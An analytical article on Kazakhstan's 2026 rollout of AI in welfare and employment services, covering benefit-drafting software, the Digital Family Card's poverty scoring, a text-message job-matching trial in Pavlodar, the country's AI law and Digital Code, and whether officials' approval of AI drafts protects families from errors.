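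The platform handles 13 kinds of local support. There used to be 66, according to *Ak Zhaiyk*'s *Казахстан сохранит полный объем госпомощи для нуждающихся* (2026) ("Kazakhstan will keep state aid for the needy in full"). The government streamlined 38 that partly duplicated others and merged the remaining 28 into 13, which have the same criteria across the country. Software can apply one set of criteria much more easily than 20 regional versions.

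| Month in 2026 | Step | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| June | The platform operates in all 20 regions | More than 55,000 applications by mid-October |
| August | AI drafts one-off payments for holidays and commemorative dates | Yertayev reported that this had begun |
| September | People can apply through eGov Mobile | Planned, no confirmation known |
| October | AI helps assign support according to need | Planned, no confirmation known |

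Holiday payments are a sensible place to start, because they probably depend mostly on a status already recorded in a register, such as being a veteran. The October step is much harder, because need depends on income, housing, health and the number of people who share the money, and any of these records may be out of date.

There is no good evidence that the October step happened on time. *Ak Zhaiyk*'s account of Prime Minister Bektenov's mid-October meeting on AI in social protection does not mention a launch. In November, Bektenov told a member of parliament that officials "can" use existing family records for a preliminary search for people in need, according to 365info.kz's *Цифровую карту семьи дополнят новой функцией* (2026) ("The Digital Family Card will gain a new function"). He was describing a possibility, so the step was probably late, although a quiet start in the second half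 of October would be easy to miss.

AI was already helping to judge need before October. When a poor family applies for targeted social assistance, software analyses photos and videos of its home and gives a recommendation on whether the family needs help. The software had processed 99,000 applications by August and more than 183,000 by mid-October. The government says it is over 89 per cent accurate. At exactly 89 per cent, about 20,000 of the 183,000 recommendations would be wrong.

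That figure would be more useful if the ministry separated the families the software wrongly classified as needy from those it wrongly classified as comfortable. The photos are also limited evidence, because someone who lost their job last month may still have a tidy room with a good sofa.

In disability cases, AI analyses the applicant's medical records and drafts a decision. It had processed 151,000 applications by August. Yertayev called the system "an independent participant" in the examination, but its independence is limited because it relies on doctors' records. If a diagnosis is missing from those records, the software can't examine the applicant for symptoms.

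Some payments may not involve an official. Yertayev also reported 12,000 "auto-assignments" since July, in which the system identifies the recipient, checks the information and assigns the payment. He did not mention a local body's decision in these cases. The time for some services fell from two days to ten minutes.

The government's action plan of 26 August includes more automated processes and "auto-signing", as Birbayeva reports in *Can Kazakhstan's AI Strategy Deliver Both Growth and Smarter Governance?* (2026). The article does not explain what a system would sign. The Digital Code lets a state system sign routine documents automatically, but it is debatable whether a benefit award is one of them.

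### How the Digital Family Card prepared the way

The new system builds on the Digital Family Card, which the state has used since 2022. The card had already linked records from different agencies and grouped them by family, which developers would otherwise have had to do before software could draft anything.

The card sorts families into five classes, A to E, according to Mun's slides. The assessment covers material position, housing, health, social position and education. It uses the Alkire–Foster method, which economists designed to measure poverty in several areas at once. Each area has a weight *w*, and *d* is 1 if the family is deprived in that area and 0 if it is not. The family's score is

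*c* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₅*d*₅

and the family counts as poor if *c* reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose that each area has a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4. (The slides give neither the weights nor the threshold.) A family with bad housing and poor health scores 0.4 and counts as poor. If the health record is missing and the software treats the gap as good health, the score falls to 0.2 and the family no longer counts, although nothing about its life has changed.

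*Ak Zhaiyk* reports that by October 2026 the card combined data from more than 30 state systems on over 20 million people in 6.2 million households. The Labour Ministry says that 480,355 families in need moved to a better-off category in 2025 and another 464,158 in 2026. The ministry does not say how many families moved down, so these figures don't show whether poverty fell. A family can also change category because a newly connected database reveals income the family already had.

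In an example from the December 2025 platform slides, the number of vulnerable families in Irgiz, a rural district in Aktobe Region, stayed between 496 and 536 from August to November. The AI recommended creating jobs there, supporting small businesses, training people and improving electricity, street lighting and rubbish collection. This advice is harmless and would suit almost any poor district.

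Officials can use the same records to stop payments. The government plans to change 14 of 36 types of payment for well-off people. More than 200 people voluntarily gave up their benefits after receiving text messages, and the ministry wants to let others do so in eGov Mobile. Bektenov also wants AI to prevent benefit fraud, which has led to many criminal cases, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Бектенов дал ряд поручений по цифровизации социальной сферы* (2026) ("Bektenov gives instructions on digitalising the social sphere"). These aims are reasonable, but a system designed to find ineligible people will make different mistakes from one designed to find eligible people.

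The next planned use of the card, according to Bektenov's November reply, is to assess how much an elderly person depends on others for care. This would require more data from health organisations.

### The job-matching trial in Pavlodar

The Labour Ministry also uses AI to match unemployed people with vacancies. Its Digital Employment Service compares a person's occupation, qualifications and skills with employers' requirements, then sends offers by text message or through eGov or the state job site Enbek.kz. It can also suggest training or a move to another region.

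The ministry tried the service in Pavlodar Region in July 2026. It sent 39,000 messages, and 962 recipients then found work, according to Pokidaev. That is about one person for every 40 messages. If some people received several messages, the share of recipients who found work was higher.

The 962 jobs do not show that the service worked, because some of the people who received the messages would have found jobs anyway. Pokidaev similarly notes that the minister's figures don't show how many people found jobs as a direct result of them.

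National figures give a rough idea of how many might have done so. Yertayev told President Tokayev in June that about 201,000 people had found work since the start of the year, according to *Vremya*'s *Токаев принял министра труда и социальной защиты населения* (2026) ("Tokayev receives the minister of labour and social protection"). That is about 40,000 a month over five months. Pavlodar Region has roughly 3.7 per cent of the country's population, so its share would be about 1,500 a month, before the trial began. The national figure is not limited to people who received a message, but 962 is not obviously a large number for the region.

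A comparison group would settle the matter. Suppose the ministry had picked half of the 39,000 people at random, sent them messages in July and made the others wait until August. If 2.5 per cent of the first half had found work in July and 2.0 per cent of the second, the messages would have raised the rate by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.3. Applied to all 39,000 people, this would mean about 195 extra jobs instead of 962. If both halves had found work at the same rate, the messages would have achieved nothing measurable. (The 2.0 per cent is invented.)

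The ministry did not plan to start in Mangystau Region until September, so July figures from there could serve as a weaker comparison. But Mangystau is an oil region on the Caspian Sea, and its job market differs from Pavlodar's for reasons unrelated to the text messages.

On 11 August Bektenov nevertheless described the service as a solution that had proved itself and ordered its expansion to every region by the end of the year. Sending the messages is cheap and probably does little harm, so expanding the service isn't reckless. But it wastes a good opportunity to test whether the messages work, because once everyone receives them, there will be no one left to compare the recipients with.

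### What the two laws require

Tokayev signed the law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 November 2025. It took effect on 18 January 2026, according to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026). The Digital Code followed in July, probably on the 11th or within a day or so. A companion law that Tokayev signed on the same day as the Code, with the same six-month delay, took effect on 11 July, according to a note in the published text of the personal data law.

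In December 2025 officials presented slides listing the AI law's safety requirements. Some items go well beyond the law. The table compares them with the binding articles in the unofficial English translations.

| Subject | Binding articles | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Owners classify their own systems as minimal, medium or high risk, and update their risk assessment at least once a year | Testing, stress tests and checks for bias |
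| Labelling | Owners must tell users that a service uses AI. Realistic fake images, audio, video and text need a visible warning and a machine-readable mark | Labelling |
| Explanation | Users can ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights, and for information about the data behind a decision | Transparent and explainable decisions |
| Logging | No article in the AI law. The Code requires records of access to state systems and of requests for a citizen's data | Mandatory logs of all the model's operations |
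| Audit | Required by the AI law for high-risk systems whose owners want a place on a list of trusted systems. Under the Code, owners may order a quality audit | Mechanisms for audit, monitoring and revision |
| Suspension | Owners must act immediately if they find a risk of a banned function, and may have to suspend the system | Withdrawal or suspension after violations |
| Automated decisions | The Code provides for an explanation and a human review of fully automated decisions | Not listed |

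Logging is the largest gap. The Code's records can show that a system requested a family's income data on 3 October, but not what the model did with the data. Without that record, an official may be unable to explain a draft a few months later, especially if developers have since replaced the model. The AI ministry could close part of the gap without a new law, because it approves the list of documents that owners must keep. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, lawyers at the firm Aequitas, expect high-risk systems to need audit logs.

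The AI law's risk levels are also a poor fit for benefits. They are based on what happens if a system stops or fails to work properly, and the high-risk level is for outcomes such as emergencies or serious harm to the economy or users. A benefits system that is always online but wrongly turns down one family in 20 might not count as high-risk. The system's owner decides which level applies.

The law also sorts systems by autonomy. A system has low autonomy if a person always makes the final choice, and medium autonomy if it makes decisions that a person can correct or cancel. Benefit drafting, as officially described, would count as low autonomy, and the 12,000 auto-assignments would probably count as medium.

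A family claiming a benefit may not be protected by either law. The AI law gives "users" the right to an explanation, and defines a user as a person who uses the system for a specific function or task. When the system drafts a benefit decision, the user is most naturally the official. A court could read the law more generously, because another article mentions users about whom decisions are made, so the family's position is uncertain.

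The Digital Code protects people who are only the subject of a decision. They can get an explanation of the main factors and ask for a review by a specialist, in the cases that other legislation sets out. But these rights apply only to fully automated decisions, which the Code defines as decisions without human involvement in assessing the circumstances or approving the result. An official who approves a draft without reading it has still approved the result, so the state may remove people's right to a proper review by adding an official to the process.

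The family still has a more general protection, because the Code requires state bodies to give reasons for decisions they make with digital technology, whether or not a person was involved. "The system found no need" would be a very weak reason, and a court should not accept it.

The AI law also bans systems that assess and classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, except where other laws allow it. The Digital Family Card, which sorts families into classes, comes close to this description. It is presumably lawful under the exception, since finding families in need is an ordinary task of a welfare state, but the limits of such scoring are left to other laws.

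### An application for the wrong child

Suppose a mother asks eGov GPT to move her younger son to another school, but the assistant prepares a transfer for his older brother. She confirms the draft without noticing the mistake, and the application goes to the school.

The parent has to notice the mistake herself, because the school sees a valid application and has no reason to doubt it. If she uses an electronic signature, the Code requires the software to notify her afterwards and normally to let her save the signed document, which gives her another chance to catch the mistake. These rules don't cover a biometric check.

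At this point, she can correct the mistake by withdrawing the application and submitting a new one. An appeal would make little sense, because the school has not made a wrong decision. The mistake becomes more serious if the younger son's place goes to another child in the meantime. She could then complain to the school or the education authority and ask it to treat her request as if it had arrived on the original date. Her best evidence would be a record of the conversation, because it would show that she named the right child.

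Liability is much less clear. Under the AI law, everyone involved in creating and operating a system is responsible according to their role. For eGov GPT, NITEC and the AI ministry are the most likely to be responsible, but it is not public which of them legally owns it. The law doesn't define the role of a developer, which Khamidullina and Greshnikov see as a serious gap when several companies have worked on one system.

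The AI law refers compensation claims to the Civil Code, which has no special rules on damage caused by AI. The mother would normally have to prove that someone acted unlawfully and was at fault, and that this caused her loss. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm comes from a complex trained model. Her own confirmation would weaken the claim further, because the operator could reply that the older boy's name was on the screen.

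She would have a stronger case if the screen had shown the younger son and the system had then submitted the older one. That would be an ordinary software fault, and nobody could blame her for approving what the screen showed. The user agreement may also limit the owner's liability, as such agreements usually do. A state service that people increasingly have to use should not be able to disclaim responsibility for its own faults.

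### A draft that leaves out a family in need

Suppose a father of three loses his job and his family applies for assistance, but the employment register still shows his old salary. The platform fetches that salary, calculates that the family earns too much and drafts a refusal. An official at the local body approves the refusal.

In this case the official has the first chance to catch the error, but the draft may look normal because it matches the register, which the law treats as reliable. To find the error, the official would have to compare the date of the salary record with what the father wrote in the application, or telephone him. The family can notice it only when the refusal arrives, and only if the reasons mention the salary.

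Neither the AI law nor the Digital Code contains an appeal procedure, so appeals generally follow Kazakhstan's Administrative Procedural and Process-Related Code, in force since July 2021. A person normally complains through the body that made the decision, within three months of learning about it. A higher body reviews the complaint, and the person can then go to court. The father also needs to have the register corrected, or his next application will probably fail too.

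The local body is responsible for the refusal because it made the decision. This helps the family, which mainly wants the benefit and any missed payments. To get them, the family has to show that it qualified, but not whether the mistake began with an employer, a database or a model. If it also wants compensation for further losses, such as interest on a loan it took out to pay the rent, proving fault becomes a problem again. Article 922 of the Civil Code may help, since it makes the state pay for harm from unlawful official acts even if nobody was at fault.

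The register's owner is responsible for the quality of the data, and the Labour Ministry, if it owns the AI system, is responsible for how the system uses that data. A family shouldn't have to work out which body is responsible for an error, since the state bodies can settle that among themselves.

The outcome is worse if the family never applied. Under the proactive model, the software searches for families in need, and this one would be missing from the list. No official would see a draft, and the family would receive no refusal that it could appeal. It might even assume that it doesn't qualify, because the state contacts families that do. The best protection is to keep ordinary applications open and tell people clearly that they may qualify even if they haven't been contacted. The ministry could also check a random sample of families that the software did not select, which is the only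 reliable way to estimate how many it misses.

### Is a human decision enough protection?

The government's main safeguard is that AI only advises and a person decides. *Ak Zhaiyk* reports that officials repeated this in October about the housing photos. In principle this is a real safeguard, because a local official can phone a family, may know that the factory in town has closed, and has to answer for the result.

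In practice, officials may simply accept what the software suggests. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. This suggests deference, but staff would also have made few changes if the software was nearly always right.

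Experiments are more encouraging. In the three studies reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), people in the Netherlands received advice that conflicted with other warning signs. They did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The participants in one study were civil servants, so officials may be no more inclined to defer to computers than to human experts, though this is limited reassurance if they defer too easily to both.

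People can also catch a machine's errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls about child abuse and neglect in an American county. A technical fault had produced wrong risk scores in some cases, and the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

Those staff probably did well because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. Having such information seems to be the most important condition, and the Kazakh systems meet it to different degrees. A local commission that has visited a family's home can tell when the software has misjudged a photo. An official who sees only the draft and the register entry behind it has no way to notice that the salary is out of date.

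Officials also have an incentive to accept a draft refusal. If an official overrides it and pays a family that turns out not to qualify, the override is on record at a time when the prime minister is asking for action against fraud. An official who wrongly accepts a refusal will probably learn of the mistake only if the family complains.

Deference could make the software look more accurate than it is. If the ministry measures the housing model's accuracy by how often local commissions agree with it, and the commissions start approving its advice automatically, the figure of 89 per cent will rise even if the model does not improve.

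Officials working alone also made mistakes, since they can be tired, prejudiced or open to bribes, and Yertayev argues that the software makes decisions more objective. This is a fair argument for using AI advice, but it doesn't show that the intended safeguard, an official's approval, will catch the AI's errors.

A sensible compromise would be to treat approvals and refusals differently. The system could award a payment automatically when the records clearly show that a family qualifies, since a wrong award costs the state some money and officials can correct it later. Before any refusal, an official would contact the family, ask whether the records are current and write down the reason in their own words. This would take more staff time than approving drafts, but less than checking every case.

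The ministry could also measure how well the safeguard works by mixing some drafts with known errors into officials' normal work and counting how many the officials catch. It would stop these drafts before they affected anyone. The human decision is a strong protection if officials catch 90 out of 100, but if they catch only ten, families are relying almost entirely on the software.
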